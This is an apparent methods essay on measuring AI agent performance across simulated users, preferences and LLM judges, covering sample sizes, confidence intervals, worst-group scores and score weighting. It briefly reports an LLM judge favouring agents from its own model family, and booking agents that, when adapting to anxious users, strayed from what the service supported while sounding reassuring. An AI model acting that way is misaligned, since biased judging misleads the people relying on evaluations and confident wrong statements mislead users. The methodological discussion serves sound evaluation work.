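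A setting is one combination of user, preference, task domain and environment, and there are far more settings than anyone can test. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use agents, deliberately has only one. It fills a computer with one fictional character's data to test whether agents can make deep use of it, and leaves open whether the results would hold for other people or devices. In τ-Emotion-Bench, Singh and colleagues combine 22 emotions with different levels of politeness, urgency and trust, which gives 594 possible kinds of customer. But there are only 580 tasks, so at least 14 of these kinds never appear.

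PrefIx shows how quickly the numbers grow. Three of its 14 attributes have three possible values and the other 11 have two, so the number of complete profiles is

$$3^3 \times 2^{11} = 55{,}296.$$

PrefIx tests only the 31 single values, although Li and colleagues designed the attributes so that researchers could combine them.

Some of these profiles are contradictory. A user who never wants to confirm anything can't also want the agent to wait for an explicit go-ahead, and this pair alone rules out a sixth of the profiles (9,216). Most of the rest are possible, and an agent that handles each preference separately might still fail when a user has two of them. For example, a user may want short answers but also want to see every parameter with a reason.

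Fewer than 20 well-chosen profiles can cover every pair of values from different attributes, since there are 445 such pairs and each profile contains 91. Software testers use this method, called pairwise testing, to look for faults that appear only when two options are combined. It would miss problems that arise only with three preferences together, and including each pair only once wouldn't be enough to measure anything precisely.

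### How precisely each setting is measured

PrefIx has only about nine samples for each preference setting. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 on the five-point scale, the 95% interval for the mean of nine ratings is

$$\pm\, 2.31 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{9}} \approx \pm 0.77.$$

The average gain in preference alignment was only 0.61. The gain is a difference between two means, so if the ratings with and without a history are independent, its interval is about ±1, wider than the ±0.77 for a single mean. If the ratings of the same tasks have a correlation of 0.5 between the two conditions, the interval is ±0.77 again.

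The average over all 283 samples is much more precise, at about ±0.12 for one condition. PrefIx can therefore show that a model's alignment improved overall, but usually not that it improved for users with a particular preference, such as brief error reports. Averaging over the four models adds less precision than it seems to, because they all worked on the same few tasks. An interval of ±0.3 for every preference setting would require about 45 samples per setting, or 1,400 in total for each model and condition.

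Small samples are especially misleading when someone looks for the best or worst setting. If 31 settings were equally good and each had nine ratings with a standard deviation of 1, the highest average would still be expected to be about 0.7 points above the true value. The same caution applies to the finding that task accuracy rose most for users who wanted the agent to ask for everything at once, since that increase was the largest of 31 changes.

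GAUGE has even fewer samples per combination. Its experiment with deliberately degraded agents had 720 conversations for 144 combinations of configuration, persona and domain, or five each. If an agent succeeds in three of five conversations, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. Bodhwani and colleagues advise developers never to base a decision on a single combination, and to average over personas and domains first.

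Repeated runs of the same task add less information than new tasks. Suppose an agent attempts each of 40 tasks five times, and the results of two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.5. The 200 runs are then worth about

$$\frac{200}{1 + (5 - 1) \times 0.5} \approx 67$$

independent ones. An interval that treats all 200 as independent would be far too narrow.

In PersonaCUABench, Li and colleagues avoid this mistake by calculating their intervals from random resamples of whole tasks. Averaged over nine models, experts' requests lowered completion by 0.185 (95% interval 0.135 to 0.240) and older users' requests by 0.287 (0.232 to 0.343). These intervals account only for variation in the choice of tasks. Each group has just one persona per domain, so a different set of older users might give a different result.

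More simulated runs needn't be very expensive. An agent run in PersonaCUABench costs $1.60 on average at list prices, so running all 74 tasks for another group of users would cost roughly $120 per model.

### Averages and the users they hide

Suppose 80% of an agent's users want few interruptions and 20% want to approve every step. A developer tests two agents on the same 100 tasks for both groups and gets these (invented) success rates:

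| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who want few interruptions | 90% | 80% |
| Users who want to approve every step | 50% | 75% |
| Average over users | 82% | 79% |
| Average over the two groups | 70% | 77.5% |
| Worst group | 50% | 75% |
| All-user success | 40–50% | 55–75% |

Agent A is better for the average user but much worse for the smaller group. Agent B scores higher if the two groups count equally, as they normally would in a benchmark with the same number of simulated users in each group. Agent A has the higher average only if more than 71% of real users want few interruptions. These shares are rarely known, so a benchmark's average depends on how many simulated users of each kind it includes.

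All-user success is the share of tasks that an agent completes for every user. It depends on whether the agent fails the same tasks for both groups, so the table gives a range. Agent B still scores higher than Agent A, because its lowest possible value is above Agent A's highest.

The right way to summarize results across users depends on the decision. A company that wants to complete as many bookings as possible needs the average over its actual users. A public service that everybody has to use has more reason to look at the group with the worst results. All-user success is useful for checking whether a particular function, such as cancelling an order, works for everyone.

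A worst-group score is also noisier than an average, and it tends to be too low. Suppose an agent serves four groups equally well and the four scores have independent standard errors of 4 percentage points. The lowest score will be about 4 points too low on average, and with 31 groups it will be about 8 points too low. A benchmark that tests more kinds of user therefore makes the same agent look worse. Researchers can avoid this bias by using one set of runs to find the worst group and another to measure its score.

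The PersonaCUABench results show how little can be concluded from a worst-group score. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest average over the four groups, at 0.496, just ahead of Grok 4.6 at 0.494. Grok had the highest worst-group score, at 0.443, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (0.433), Kimi K3 (0.432) and Qwen (0.431). These margins are much too small to be meaningful. The scores also come from different groups, since the worst group was young users for Grok, older users for Qwen and Kimi, and practical users for Claude.

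### When a 4 isn't a 4

Satisfaction ratings are also hard to compare because raters can use the same scale differently. A 4 from an easily pleased customer may mean less than a 4 from a demanding one. Psychologists have the same difficulty when they compare questionnaire scores between countries or age groups. They say a scale has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying opinion tend to give the same answers, whichever group they belong to.

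Let $q$ be how well an interaction served a user, and $x$ the rating it gets from a rater in group $g$. In a simple model,

$$x = a_g + b_g q + e,$$

where $a_g$ is the group's leniency, $b_g$ is how strongly its ratings respond to quality, and $e$ is random error. If both $a_g$ and $b_g$ are the same for two groups, we can compare their average ratings. If only $b_g$ is the same, a rise of half a point means the same thing in both groups, but a 4 does not. If $b_g$ also differs, even the gains aren't comparable.

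LLM judges differ in leniency. In GAUGE, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the agents in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.92), but GPT-5.5's ratings were about 0.8 points lower on the seven-point scale. Bodhwani and colleagues therefore counted a conversation as satisfactory from 4 points up when GPT-5.5 was the judge, and from 5 points up otherwise. Such a difference doesn't matter when one judge rates every agent, but ratings from two papers that used different judges would not be meaningfully comparable.

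A shift in scores between judges is worse when it depends on the agent being rated. Opus's scores exceeded GPT-5.5's by 0.75 points more for Claude agents than for other agents. Bodhwani and colleagues call this self-preference, which is plausible, but we can't tell from this comparison alone whether Opus scored Claude agents too high or GPT-5.5 scored them too low.

Differences between personas, such as the gap in satisfaction between GAUGE's anxious and skeptical customers, are harder to interpret because the less satisfied one may be a stricter rater or may have had a less pleasant conversation.

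Ratings can also mean different things in different domains. The simulated users who sent PersonaCUABench's original instructions had no persona, so personality can't explain differences between their ratings. Agents completed 48% of productivity tasks and received an average rating of 4.49 out of 5, but they completed 84% of community tasks and received only 3.36. The productivity tasks are all action tasks, where the user mostly has to believe the agent's report that it has, for example, sent an email. For community tasks, the user can read the answer and see what is missing. These averages cover only nine productivity tasks and four community tasks, but they are a good reason not to conclude from ratings that agents are better at email than at research.

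Survey researchers use anchoring vignettes to test for differences in how people use a rating scale, and the method would be easy to adapt. Every persona and judge would rate the same small set of finished conversations. If the skeptical customer rates all of them about a point lower than the anxious one, most of the gap comes from how the two use the scale. The set should contain conversations that both customers have reason to value equally, such as a clear success and an obvious failure. It should leave out a conversation in which the agent asks for confirmation six times, because two users can reasonably disagree about how good that is.

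Correcting the ratings afterwards is less reliable. Bodhwani and colleagues used human ratings to adjust for each persona's bias, which raised the correlation between the ratings and task success from 0.71 to 0.80. When they applied the method to personas it hadn't been fitted to, the correlation fell to 0.68, below the original 0.71. So a correction probably needs human ratings for each new kind of user.

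### Preferences that conflict

An agent can't always satisfy all of a user's preferences, because two of them may conflict. In PrefIx, one user never wants to confirm anything and another wants to approve every retry after an error. A real person could easily want both, and a sensible agent would treat the second preference as an exception to the first. But PrefIx's expected sequences cover each preference separately, so they don't specify which should take priority.

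A preference can also conflict with the rules the agent must follow. Suppose an airline requires its agent to get a customer's approval before charging a card, but the customer has asked not to be interrupted. A score based on that preference would penalize the agent for following the policy and reward it for breaking it. The scorer should instead judge how well the agent served the preference only by the choices the policy allows, such as whether it combined two approvals in one message.

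Adapting to a user can make an agent less accurate. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) tested booking agents with simulated users who had different personality traits. When the agent adapted to a user high in neuroticism, it offered more reassurance and better-tailored recommendations, but it stuck less closely to what the booking service supported. This could be especially bad for a nervous customer, because reassurance makes a wrong statement more convincing.

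### One score or several

The simplest way to combine task success and preference scores into a single number is a weighted sum, but the weights can decide which model ranks higher. In π-Bench, GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 1.5 points on proactivity but trailed it by 2 points on completeness. GPT-5.4 therefore has the higher combined score only if proactivity gets more than 57% of the weight, and nothing in π-Bench justifies choosing a weight above that threshold over one below it.

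Weighting task success and preference scores equally may not give them equal influence on how agents rank. If success rates vary between agents by 20 percentage points and preference scores by only 3, the ranking will depend almost entirely on success rates.

Sometimes the weight isn't visible. In τ-Emotion-Bench, the reward is −1 when a fed-up customer ends the conversation. If a success is worth 1 and an ordinary failure 0, an agent that satisfies half its customers and drives away the other half has an average reward of 0, the same as an agent that fails every time without driving anyone away. This scoring may be reasonable for choosing training examples, but many companies would prefer the first agent. The published success rates avoid this problem by counting an angry departure as an ordinary failure, but they therefore don't distinguish between the two.

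Alternatively, a developer might set a minimum threshold, such as 90% task success, and choose the agent with the best preference score among those that qualify. An agent then can't make up for wrong bookings with a pleasant manner. Thresholds also suit rules that an agent must not break. But small differences near the threshold can determine which agents qualify. In tests with 100 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of exactly 90% would fall below the threshold about 42% of the time, while one with a true rate of 85% would reach it about 10% of the time. Requiring the lower end of the 95% interval to reach 90% would exclude nearly all agents with a true rate below 90%, but an agent would then have to solve about 96 of the 100 tasks.

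Separate scores require no weights and are often enough. If one agent is clearly better on both, it ranks higher under any weighting. Otherwise, the developer has to decide which score matters more, and it is better to do so openly. Bodhwani and colleagues also recommend certifying success and satisfaction separately, because each covers something the other misses. If a single number is unavoidable, its publisher can state the weights and the range of weights over which the ranking stays the same, as with the 57% above.

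### What a comparable report would contain

Two research groups could compare their results much more easily if each published a table like this one, whose numbers are invented:

| User's preference | Runs | Task success | Preference followed | Task success, second simulator | Task success with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | 200 | 84% (78–88) | 71% (64–77) | 79% | 30 of 40 |
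| No questions | 200 | 79% (73–84) | 89% (84–93) | 80% | 29 of 40 |

Each run here is a different task, so the runs can be treated as independent when calculating the intervals in brackets. The agent is about equally successful with both users but clearly better at keeping quiet than at asking for approval. Averaging the two rows, or averaging success and preference, would hide this.

The report would also need to state:

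- the versions of the agent, simulated user and judge, with their instructions;
- what counts as a success, and what an agent scores if it guesses or does nothing;
- how many different tasks and users the runs cover, and how the researchers chose them;
- which settings they chose in advance and which they singled out after seeing the results;
- how the judges and personas rated a shared set of conversations, if the report includes satisfaction.

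At least two models should play the user. When Bodhwani and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.4 as the customer, the correlation between the informed judge's ranking of the 25 agents and the agents' success only fell from 0.94 to 0.93. But in τ-Emotion-Bench, changing the simulated customer changed which agent came first. A developer can't know in advance whether the choice of simulator will affect the results, but can easily run the benchmark with both models and report any comparison that depends on the simulator.

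The test with people can be smaller, but 40 conversations per row are only enough to detect large problems. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between agents that succeed with 80% and 60% of people, a researcher needs about 80 conversations per agent, or about 290 if the rates are 80% and 70%. Using these larger samples makes sense for the comparisons that matter most to the decision, such as those between the two leading agents or those involving a group that appears badly served in the simulated results.

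The results of the test with people also go out of date, since those for one agent and simulator may not apply to a new pair. Bodhwani and colleagues advise repeating their check of the ratings when the judge, the simulated user or the set of candidate agents changes, or when the candidates are very close, rather than at fixed intervals. The same rule would suit the test with people.
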